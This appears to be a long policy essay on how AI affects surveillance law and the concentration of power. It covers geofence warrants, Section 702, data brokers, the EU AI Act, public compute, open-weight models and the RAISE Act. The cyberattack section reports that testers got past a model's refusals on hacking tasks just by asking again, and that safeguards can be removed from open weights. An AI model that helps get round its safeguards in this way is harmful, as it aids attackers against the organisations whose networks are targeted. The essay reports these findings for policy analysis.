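All three records could put her near the same building at the same time, but only obtaining the first normally involves a judge. Police might need a warrant to demand an app company's records but be able to buy the same records from a broker. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what phone and internet companies may give the government, but it generally lets them sell customer records, though not the contents of messages, to private buyers.

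### Chatrie v. United States

On 20 May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Camera footage and witnesses suggested he had been talking on a phone, but the police had no suspect. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) describes how they found one with a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data about every phone near a certain place at a certain time.

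Google first gave the police anonymous records of 19 people who were within 150 metres of the credit union in the hour around the robbery. The police chose nine of them and received two hours of their movements, including those beyond the 150-metre radius. They then chose three, whose names Google supplied. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and left for a residential neighbourhood straight afterwards. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

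On 29 June 2026 the court ruled 6–3 that obtaining Chatrie's location records was a search. It had reached the same conclusion in 2018 about records from mobile-phone masts. Those records located a phone about 101 times a day, to within an eighth of a square mile at best. Google's Location History did so about 720 times a day, to within about 20 metres.

The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to share it with Google. The second argument relies on the third-party doctrine, under which people can lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give a company. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) explains that the court still ruled that obtaining the data was a search. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that people do not give up their privacy by using a phone normally.

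The ruling will probably not help Chatrie himself. According to UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), courts will likely admit the evidence because the police relied on a warrant in good faith. Google has stored Location History on users' own devices since July 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants. But many other apps collect location data, and police who demand it will now normally need a warrant.

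The justices did not decide whether geofence warrants can ever be valid. *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People’s Location Data* notes that a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Fourth Amendment prohibits them completely. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have found the warrant in this case unlawful because no judge supervised how Google and the police narrowed the list.

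*Chatrie* also leaves open whether the government conducts a search when it buys location records, since the police in this case had demanded them. Someone whose data an agency bought could argue that the records reveal just as much however the agency got them. The government could reply that it may buy whatever any company can buy. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, considers location records a person's own "papers and effects". His approach might protect bought data better, since a broker would be selling something that belongs to someone else, but no other justice joined his opinion.

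### Location data that agencies buy

According to a report that the Director of National Intelligence declassified in 2023, commercially available information can reveal the kind of sensitive facts about nearly everyone that agencies could once get only by targeting a person. A 2024 law stops data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but no federal law generally stops them from selling it to American police.

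The House of Representatives voted 219–199 in April 2024 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have made agencies get a court order for much of the data they buy. The Senate never voted on it. Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026) lists three rival surveillance reform bills that members of Congress have introduced since. Versions of all three from 2023 and 2024 would also have restricted government data purchases. None has become law.

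Montana went further than Congress in 2025, when it became the first state to stop its agencies from buying certain personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The law does not bind federal agencies such as ICE.

A ban that only stopped agencies from buying data would be easy to evade. An agency could pay a company to analyse the data and report only the answers, such as which phones had been at a meeting. The ban would also have to cover that service and data that one agency receives from another.

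### Local limits on licence-plate cameras

American courts have long held that drivers have little privacy on public roads, where anyone can see them. A large camera network weakens that reasoning, because no passer-by sees a car everywhere it goes. In 2020 the highest court in Massachusetts considered a case in which police had used four cameras on the two bridges to Cape Cod to follow a suspected drug dealer. It ruled that this was not a search, but that tracking a car with enough cameras in enough places would be.

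*Chatrie* did not settle how many cameras a network needs before tracking someone with it counts as a search. In a month, Flock's network scans the average American vehicle about 70 times, whereas Location History recorded a phone's position more than 21,000 times. Plate readings are therefore much less revealing on their own, though AI can fill some of the gaps by combining them with other records.

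Some states have set their own limits on police use of licence plate readers. New Hampshire makes police delete plate readings within three minutes unless they match a vehicle the police are looking for. Virginia allows 21 days in most cases and restricts what police may use the system for. Illinois forbids police to share plate data for immigration enforcement, but in August 2025 a state audit found that Flock had let US Customs and Border Protection see Illinois data. Flock then paused its pilot programmes with federal agencies.

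Requiring police to delete data quickly is harder to evade than a rule about how they use it, because nobody can search deleted data, however good AI becomes. But it also makes some crimes harder to investigate. Under New Hampshire's rule, police can spot a stolen car as it passes, but if they identify a murderer the next day, they cannot look back for the murderer's car.

### Section 702 and Americans' messages

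Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let intelligence agencies collect foreigners' calls, emails and texts from American communications companies. The targets had to be outside the United States. A special surveillance court approved the general procedures once a year, and the agencies did not need a separate court order for each target. KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026) puts the number of targets at nearly 350,000 a year.

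The programme also collects messages from Americans. If an engineer in Ohio emails a colleague abroad who is a target, the email may enter the database. An FBI agent can later search the database for the engineer's name without a warrant, even though the agent would have needed one to intercept the engineer's email directly.

Courts disagree about whether this second step is a separate search. According to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*, a 2019 appeals court opinion supported the view that it needs a warrant or a recognised exception, and so did a trial judge in December 2024. The surveillance court has rejected that view. If the appeals court and the trial judge are right, the Constitution limits at least some analysis of data the government already holds.

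Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but collection under it continues. The surveillance court had approved the latest procedures on 17 March, and the Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, explains that such approvals remain valid until they expire, even if the law lapses first. The court settled a similar question in 2008, when it ruled against Yahoo, which had refused to obey an order issued under an earlier law that had lapsed.

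After March 2027 the government would generally need a separate court order for each target whose communications it wants to collect in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the government would have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. With nearly 350,000 targets a year, the court would have to consider almost 1,000 applications a day, so the programme could not continue near its present size.

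The public debate has also gone ahead without the court's opinion of 17 March. The leaders of the Senate intelligence committee, one from each party, asked the government to declassify and publish it within 15 days. Senator Ron Wyden, who wants a warrant requirement, read their letter into the Congressional Record on 30 April. The Congressional Research Service found no sign of publication by 22 June, but noted that such opinions often take several months to appear.

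The delay matters because voters and most outside experts cannot assess how well the current rules work without knowing what problems the court found. For example, an earlier opinion that the government released in 2023 revealed that the FBI had searched the database for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

Congress has tried to renew the law without agreeing on a warrant requirement. On 29 April the House voted 235–191 to extend it to April 2029. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the bill would require FBI lawyers to approve searches for Americans and intelligence officials to review those searches every month, and that people who knowingly broke the rules could face criminal penalties. On 5 June the Senate declined, 47–52, to take up the bill, which also contained an unrelated ban on a central bank digital currency.

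Supporters then looked for a larger bill to attach the renewal to. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to use the annual defence bill. Reform groups object that this would prevent a separate vote on warrants. The question was still unsettled on 18 November (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wants a renewal this year because he expects the next Congress to pass a very different law. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) quotes Wyden as saying he has never felt so close to real reform.

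A government could avoid the limits of Section 702 in at least two ways. It could collect more under the president's own authority, and two Republican committee chairs have already urged the administration to draft an executive order for that purpose if necessary. It could also search the data in a way that does not legally count as a search. In October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general described an FBI filter that let staff find particular Americans' messages without the system logging a query. If a law requires a warrant only for a "query", the requirement might not cover an AI system that reads the whole database and suggests names.

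### Data the government already holds

The Privacy Act of 1974 limits how federal agencies share records about citizens and permanent residents. In October 2026 Judge Denise Cote ruled that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) broke the law when it gave the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting team, access to the records of tens of millions of current and former federal workers and job applicants. FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* reports that the government gave no credible reason why DOGE needed the records.

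Federal workers had sued in February 2025 and won a preliminary order that June. Cote has not yet decided on a remedy, and many DOGE staff have left the government. She could order the deletion of any copies they made, as the workers have asked, but it would be hard to check that nobody kept one.

Other plaintiffs have been less successful. Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reports that a federal judge allowed the health department's plan to share aid recipients' information with agencies including the Department of Homeland Security. The nonprofits that sued had not shown that the recipients faced irreparable harm. Such harm is hard to prove before it happens, and it may be too late to prevent once an agency has combined the records with its own.

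### The unions' lawsuit over monitored speech

The First Amendment's protection of free speech can limit what the government does with publicly available information. In October 2025, three unions representing car workers, communications workers and teachers sued the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security. They allege that the government uses AI to monitor what visa and green-card holders write on social media and punishes those whose views it dislikes.

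The EFF, a digital rights group that represents the unions, summarised a survey from the complaint. Of the respondents who knew about the monitoring, over 60% in the car workers' union and over 30% in the communications workers' union said they had changed what they did on social media. Among noncitizens, the figures were over 80% and over 40%. Some had deleted their accounts or stayed away from protests, and one had decided not to report unpaid wages.

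The survey probably overstates how common this is. It counts only members who had heard of the programme, and those who felt strongly may have been more likely to reply. It also cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of officials' public threats to revoke visas.

The U.S. government (2026) argued that the order the unions wanted would interfere with how it administers immigration law. On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the case. *Feds Can't Ax Unions' Suit Over AI Monitoring Of Noncitizens* (Clough, 2026) reports that the judge let the case proceed because the unions are not challenging anyone's deportation. At this stage a judge generally assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the unions still have to prove that the programme works as they say and that it silenced their members.

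Getting this far is hard, because people often cannot challenge surveillance they cannot prove. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a case against Section 702 partly because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their messages. In the unions' case, by contrast, officials had announced that they were checking noncitizens' posts. A secret programme would be harder to challenge in court, though it would also frighten fewer people.

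In a related case that has gone further, a federal judge in July 2026 suspended a policy of denying visas to people or deporting them because of their work on content moderation. *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers* (Tagliasacchi and Snyder, 2026) reports that the judge found the policy probably unconstitutional because it targeted one side of a debate. This targeting was easier to show because the policy was openly about people's work. If officials used AI to find critics and then deported them for minor visa violations, a court would have to work out the real motive.

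### The EU's bans and their exceptions

The EU's AI Act restricts some uses of AI even when the government obtained the data lawfully. Its bans took effect in February 2025.

| Banned use | Main exceptions |
|---|---|
| Scoring people's behaviour or character in ways that lead to unjustified or unrelated harm | None specific to police |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality | Helping a person assess evidence already linked to a crime |
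| Scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build a recognition database | None specific to police |
| Using biometric data to infer race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation | Some sorting of lawfully acquired data, including by police |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety reasons |
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Finding certain victims and missing people, stopping attacks, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes |

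Police need a national law that allows live facial recognition, and approval from a court or an independent authority, before they can use it. In an emergency, they can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours. The rules for searching recorded video are weaker, and most of them do not apply until December 2027.

The Act's largest exception is for AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs it. A government that wanted to watch its opponents could give the job to an intelligence agency, although national courts and human rights law might still stop it.

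In March 2025, weeks after the AI Act's first bans took effect, Hungary passed a law that allowed a ban on Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who took part. Critics said this broke the Act, but Hungary could argue that matching still images after a march was not the live recognition the Act restricts. More than 100,000 people still marched in Budapest that June, and the police later said they would not penalise participants. The size of the crowd probably protected them at least as much as the Act did.

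Enforcement has been slow. Companies that break the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, but regulators could not impose these fines until August 2025, and none was publicly reported in the bans' first year. Each country decides whether and how much its own public authorities can be fined. The enforcement of older privacy law is not encouraging either. The Dutch privacy regulator fined Clearview AI €30.5 million in 2024 for building its database of faces, and the company replied that the decision was unenforceable because it had no business in the EU.

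Germany's constitutional court has come closer to regulating analysis itself. In 2023 it struck down laws in two states, Hesse and Hamburg, that let police analyse their existing databases automatically. It held that combining lawfully held records can intrude on privacy separately from collecting them, so police need a sufficiently serious reason for broad analysis. Hesse rewrote its law and kept using its Palantir software.

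### The public-safety case

Surveillance solves crimes that other methods do not. Police in Midlothian investigated an armed bank robbery for more than three weeks without a suspect before they asked for Google's data. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests that it attributed to live facial recognition, with ten false alerts from more than three million faces scanned. Some of the people arrested might have escaped under stricter rules.

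The intelligence agencies make a similar case for Section 702. According to the government, more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from the programme (Michigan Public, 2026). That figure does not measure how much officials would miss without it. Even so, many critics accept that the programme is valuable. Representative Brad Knott, a Republican who worries about Americans' rights, called it "undeniably useful" against foreign attacks.

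The dispute is mostly about how much a warrant requirement would hinder investigations. Stewart Baker, a former lawyer for the National Security Agency, told Congress that officials should not need a second permission to look at information they have already collected lawfully. An agent who finds an American's address in a terrorist's messages may want to know at once whether that person is an accomplice or a target, and may not yet have probable cause to believe either.

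The FBI reported 5,518 searches for Americans in Section 702 data in 2024, or about 15 a day, though it is uncertain how many more its staff made with the filter. Judges could probably handle 15 a day if agents could search first in a real emergency and seek approval within a day, as the EU allows for live facial recognition. Cases in which an agent has a reasonable suspicion but not enough evidence for a warrant would be harder, and some useful searches would not happen.

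An emergency exception also gives a government an obvious way to evade the rule, since officials could call every search urgent. If judges saw every request afterwards, they would notice this and could order the agency to delete what it had found. They could not do so if the agency decided which searches to report.

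## Whether wider access to AI would spread power

Competition law and limits on surveillance restrain companies and governments that already have power. Another approach is to give other people more power by letting them use AI on better terms or share in the income it generates.

| Proposal | Effect on companies | Effect on governments |
|---|---|---|
| Public compute and models | Users gain another supplier | Officials gain influence over who can use AI |
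| Open-weight models | Developers lose control over price and use | Agencies can use the models too |
| Collective bargaining over data | Developers have to pay or accept conditions | Agencies may find less data to buy |
| Taxes and public stakes | Owners keep less of the profit | Governments gain revenue |
| AI for legislatures, courts and journalists | Investigators can check more of what companies do | Investigators can check more of what the executive does |

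Access alone does not spread power very far. Around a billion people can use OpenAI's products, but OpenAI still decides what the products cost and what they will do. How far access spreads power depends largely on whether the supplier can withdraw that access.

### Public compute and public models

A government can buy AI chips, or subsidise their use, so that researchers and small companies can build models they could not otherwise afford. India's IndiaAI Mission is a large programme of this kind. Its five-year budget is Rs 10,372 crore (a little over $1 billion), and 44% of that is for compute. By June 2026 it had made more than 45,000 chips available, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. Users pay about Rs 65 (roughly 70 US cents) per chip per hour.

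Epoch AI estimates that Google alone owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. If each chip in India's national programme matches an H100, the programme has 0.9% as much compute as Google. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI's estimate is adjusted for the speed of each type of chip and India's total is not. But even if the programme's chips were on average twice as fast as an H100, it would have less than 2% of Google's compute.

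The programme has approved far less work than its chips could do. By August it had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects (*Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026)), which 45,000 chips running around the clock would provide in under nine days. Unless that total leaves out the largest users, something besides a shortage of chips is also holding the programme back.

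The programme's weakest point is that it leaves the rest of the supply chain unchanged. The Indian Express' *India’s GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end* explains that the government mostly pays for discounts on chips that private companies own. Those chips are imported. In November 2026 the government unveiled three new models from the programme, which was meant to reduce India's reliance on American technology. ZenteiQ, a company in Bengaluru, had trained two of them using the chips and cloud of Google, the world's largest owner of AI compute.

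The models themselves are harder to take away because they can run on a customer's own machines without an internet connection. A hospital with a copy could keep using it if a foreign supplier withdrew.

Sahdev (2026), in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, objects that chips age quickly and that compute gets cheaper without public money. He would spend more on collecting data in India's many languages. He is right that reaching a given level of AI ability gets cheaper every year. But the rent for some older Nvidia chips doubled in 2026, and start-ups that need chips today have to pay it.

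People also disagree about who should get the chips. Singh, in *India's AI compute race*, quotes Omprakash Subbarao, head of the research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, who worries that first-come, first-served allocation would favour institutions that are good at writing proposals. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India would give most of the compute to a few strong teams, because scale matters so much in training leading models. Balaji's plan would probably produce better models, but it would spread power less, and officials would choose the teams.

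The United States has put much less public money into widening access. Its National AI Research Resource has supported more than 800 research projects since January 2024, but MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* notes that the resource still has no permanent legal status. In August 2026 the National Science Foundation announced $100 million for up to ten regional hubs. CC Daily's *NSF launches $100M AI hub program* (2026) reports that each hub will get $4 million to $12 million over five years for coordination and training, and that its partners must find the compute themselves. By comparison, Anthropic's contract with xAI could cost up to $15 billion a year.

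Switzerland comes closer to full public ownership. In September 2025, two federal universities released Apertus, a language model they had trained on Alps, a public supercomputer with about 10,000 Nvidia chips. They published the weights, the code and details of the training data, so outsiders can check how they built it. Most companies that release open-weight models publish much less.

None of these programmes is big enough to move a monopoly from companies to the state. The more immediate danger is that officials use their control over access to favour their own side. TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* reports that 78 of the 190 projects India had approved by March 2026 were with government bodies. Many of these may be harmless, but a ministry that approves applications could support a police surveillance project and reject a university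 team that wanted to study that project. An independent committee that had to publish its reasons would make such favouritism harder.

A single state laboratory that held all the best models would be a monopoly. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, was sceptical of a Manhattan Project for AI and generally wary of putting all development in one international institution. She preferred the example of Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. In her version, an international body would hire several competing AI developers. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) mentions shared international compute facilities as another way to reduce dependence on a few suppliers. Those facilities would also need protection against political control over who may use them.

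### Open-weight models

Publishing a model's weights takes away its developer's control over who uses it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the benefits to organisations, which can run the model without sending data to the developer, adapt it and keep using it for as long as they like. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, customers lost access to them for weeks. No government could have recalled an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

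Users still need chips to run a model. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, which take about a terabyte of memory at one byte each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so loading the model takes at least 13 of them. At India's subsidised rate, those 13 chips would cost about $9 an hour, which a small company could afford. But serving millions of customers would take thousands of chips, and few organisations other than the large cloud companies have that many to spare.

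Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, doubt that open models can spread power on their own, because the companies with the most capital can make the most money from a free model and may also have better closed models.

The supply of new open-weight models also depends on companies with their own interests, and Meta has already begun withholding some of its weights. Many of the best open-weight models now come from Chinese companies and may have a political slant that users don't notice and so can't remove. Nvidia is trying to buy the main site for sharing open-weight models, and it benefits whenever people need chips to run them.

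Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monoliths*, suggest making better use of small models with a router, a program that would send each question to whichever of thousands of models suited it best, based on ratings from independent "judge" models. A legal question might go to a model trained on recent cases, and simple arithmetic to a very cheap one. This could help specialist developers find customers, but whoever ran a popular router would decide which developers got the work. Several of the paper's authors work for Martian, a company that develops routers.

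Open weights do little to restrain governments, which can use the models as freely as anyone else. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen Russian hackers adapt and retrain open models instead of building their own, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

### Collective bargaining over data

Information is expensive to produce and almost free to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Copyright has traditionally protected its producers, as has the effort of finding anything useful in a mass of documents. Vincent and colleagues argue that AI weakens both protections, because it can extract what is valuable from a text without copying the exact words. Most of the profit then goes to whoever has the most capital to exploit the information.

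One proposed remedy is for journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users to pool the rights to their data in organisations that negotiate for them with AI companies and some state bodies. The negotiations would cover payment, how the data may be used and what the companies and state bodies must report about it.

Suppose the archives of 1,000 local newspapers are worth $100 million a year to an AI developer, but overlap so much that losing any one of them would cost it only $10,000. If the newspapers negotiate separately, none can get more than $10,000, so together they get at most $10 million. A group that could withhold all 1,000 archives could ask for far more. But if 300 newspapers broke away and sold separately, the developer might get most of what it needed from them.

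No such organisation yet bargains with AI developers across a whole economy. The closest thing to a large collective payment came from a lawsuit brought by authors, which Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion in September 2025. The settlement came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and equals about 9% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The authors had leverage because Anthropic had downloaded pirated copies. The judge had already ruled that training on books the company had bought was fair use, which needs no permission. If other courts agree, a developer could buy one copy of each book and owe the authors nothing more.

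The main weakness of collective bargaining is that data producers may have no legal right to refuse the use of their data. Competition authorities might also treat joint negotiation as price-fixing. Vincent and colleagues want the authorities to say clearly that it is allowed, but they acknowledge that a bargaining group could become a harmful cartel. Agreeing on a price would also be difficult, because it is hard to measure how much one archive improves a model.

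High licence fees could protect the largest AI companies, since a start-up cannot afford a $100 million licence as Google can. Vincent and colleagues suggest a licence that lets everyone except the market leaders use some pooled data freely.

Bargaining could limit how much data governments can buy. If millions of phone users jointly refused to let apps sell their location data, for example, police would have less to buy from brokers. But a state can often use its legal powers to demand the data anyway.

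### Taxes and public stakes

A government can also leave AI companies in private hands and take a share of their profits. Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, uses a model of the US economy to ask how productive AI would have to become to pay every adult $12,000 a year. That would cost about 11% of gross domestic product, and Nayebi uses it as a yardstick, not a recommendation. If everything else in the model stays the same, the answer is

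P = 5.6 × (0.145/T)^0.66

where P is how productive AI must be at the tasks it can automate, as a multiple of today's automation, and T is the share of income from AI that the public receives. The current value of T is about 0.145, based on what US companies actually pay in federal corporate tax.

At the public's current share of the income, automation would have to become 5.6 times as productive. That falls to 3.2 times if the public receives a third of the income, and the formula gives about 1.6 with full public ownership (T = 1). Nayebi concludes that most of the benefit comes from reaching a moderate share. Full nationalisation would still halve the requirement from 3.2 to 1.6, but only if the state could run the companies as cheaply as their present owners.

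The model tests what governments could afford and does not predict when AI will become that productive. It also assumes that AI creates no new kinds of work. The first figure, 5.6, ranges from 4.8 to 7.6 depending on the assumed cost of running AI.

Nayebi also finds that concentrated markets make such payments easier to fund. Suppose an AI monopolist makes $90 billion a year, and competition would lower prices until the whole industry made $30 billion. A one-third tax would raise $30 billion from the monopolist but only $10 billion from the competitive industry. Customers would be $60 billion better off under competition, but the government would find that gain much harder to tax and share out.

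Nayebi points out that the same concentration makes governments and customers more dependent on a few suppliers. A government that relied on the monopolist's $30 billion would also have less reason to enforce competition law against it. Taxing a monopoly spreads its money but leaves its owners in control, so it does little to reduce their power over prices, jobs or political debate.

Norway's oil fund shows that a state can share concentrated profits on a large scale. The fund is worth around $2 trillion, and politicians normally aim to spend no more than about 3% of it a year. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found its oil. Abu Dhabi also has large state funds, but its rulers do not answer to voters. MGX, a state-backed investor there, bought a stake in OpenAI in 2024, which gave the monarchy rather than its subjects a share in AI.

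A government funded by AI revenue would also need its citizens less, but paying them directly may help. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and politicians who cut it risk angering voters. However, the dividend gives residents no say over the oil companies.

Government stakes in companies also create a conflict of interest. The US government took about 10% of the chip maker Intel in August 2025, so it now gains when a company it regulates does well. Countries without large AI companies may have little to tax, because a foreign developer can book its profits elsewhere through licence fees and cloud contracts.

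### AI for legislatures, courts and journalists

In her interview with Qureshi, Hadshar also says she wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists to have AI as good as the executive's. She mainly fears much stronger AI. If today's systems never improved, she would worry about moderate but not extreme concentration of power. But today's models could already do much of the work she has in mind for these institutions.

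Giving legislatures and courts access to AI would reduce the executive's advantage in handling large amounts of information. If New York's city council had the logs of the police's surveillance system, it could use a model to look for officers who repeatedly search for the same person without an open case. Congressional staff could check an agency's description of its AI against thousands of pages of contracts and manuals, and a judge could check whether a warrant application left out evidence in the case file. Staff would know where to look, though they would have to verify anything important.

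Price is not the main obstacle to wider access. In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the US government for $1. But a legislature that accepts such an offer depends on a company it is supposed to oversee, and the company can raise the price later. Using several suppliers would reduce this dependence. A newspaper could run an open-weight model on its own machines, which would also keep its sources' documents away from AI companies.

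The proposal is weakest where the executive refuses to release records, because AI cannot analyse them. The public could not have used better models to learn what the surveillance court decided in its secret opinion of March 2026, or how US officials review new AI models before release. Legislatures and courts also need the authority to act on what they find. AI would therefore help most where they already have legal access to records but lack the staff to read them.

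### Wider access and cyberattacks

Giving more people access to AI also gives it to criminals. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers are using software originally designed to test an organisation's defences. The software directs AI agents, which can run continuously, to search a network for weaknesses. The agency says attacks have become cheaper largely because attackers combine this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

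Those resellers sell unauthorised access to AI services that developers run themselves, so some of these attacks would continue even if nobody published another open-weight model. The NCSC also found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

The danger may still grow. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that the AI available in April 2026 made hacking much more accessible to people without special expertise. In an earlier study, also by RAND, AI gave people no statistically significant help.

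AISI tested models on a simulated attack on a company's network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far as a leading closed model released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse, but a long run cost $1.19, compared with about $85 for the closed model, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts for the price of one. The simulation had no staff defending the network, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-defended company.

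Developers of closed models can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw a model. Developers permanently lose those options once a model's weights are public, and anyone with a copy can remove many of its safeguards. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals just by asking again.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that it is no longer possible to keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users. That may be true in the long run, but the months before open models catch up are valuable to defenders. In a pilot, the NCSC used leading AI models to look for flaws in government software and found hundreds of potential problems, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. Developers could give defenders early access to a model with strong hacking abilities and publish its weights only after defenders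 had fixed the most serious flaws.

Someone would have to decide which models to delay, and a published threshold for dangerous abilities would make that authority harder to abuse. A model can help a newspaper search contracts without being good at breaking into networks.

Cyber defence also affects who holds power. The NCSC warns of a widening gap between organisations that use AI to protect themselves and those with weak security. A small hospital that cannot keep up may move its systems to Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, where specialists can defend them. This could make the hospital safer, but it would also increase its dependence on one of the largest owners of compute.

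### Safety rules and small developers

Rules on powerful models can protect the public, but they can also protect established companies from competition, because much of the cost of complying with a safety law is fixed. If writing safety plans, running tests and reporting incidents costs $10 million a year, a start-up with $20 million in revenue would have to spend half its revenue on compliance, while a company with $30 billion would spend about 0.03%.

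New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, avoids most of this problem because its main duties apply only to companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A company just above the threshold would spend 2% of its revenue on the same $10 million of compliance, while a smaller one would not have to spend anything on these duties.

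The exemption makes it hard to argue that this law keeps start-ups out. A developer that expects to grow past $500 million will have to prepare for the rules, but it should be able to afford them by the time they apply.

Revenue is a poor measure of danger, however. Safe Superintelligence, a US start-up, raised about $2 billion in 2025 without a product to sell. A company like that could train a very capable model and still fall below the threshold. The law could close this gap by also covering any developer that spends more than a set amount on compute. Small companies would remain exempt, and a developer that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model can afford to write a safety plan.

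The RAISE Act imposes duties on developers, so it does not restrict what a police force or intelligence agency does with a model. A government can require every AI company to test its models carefully and still use those models to watch its opponents.
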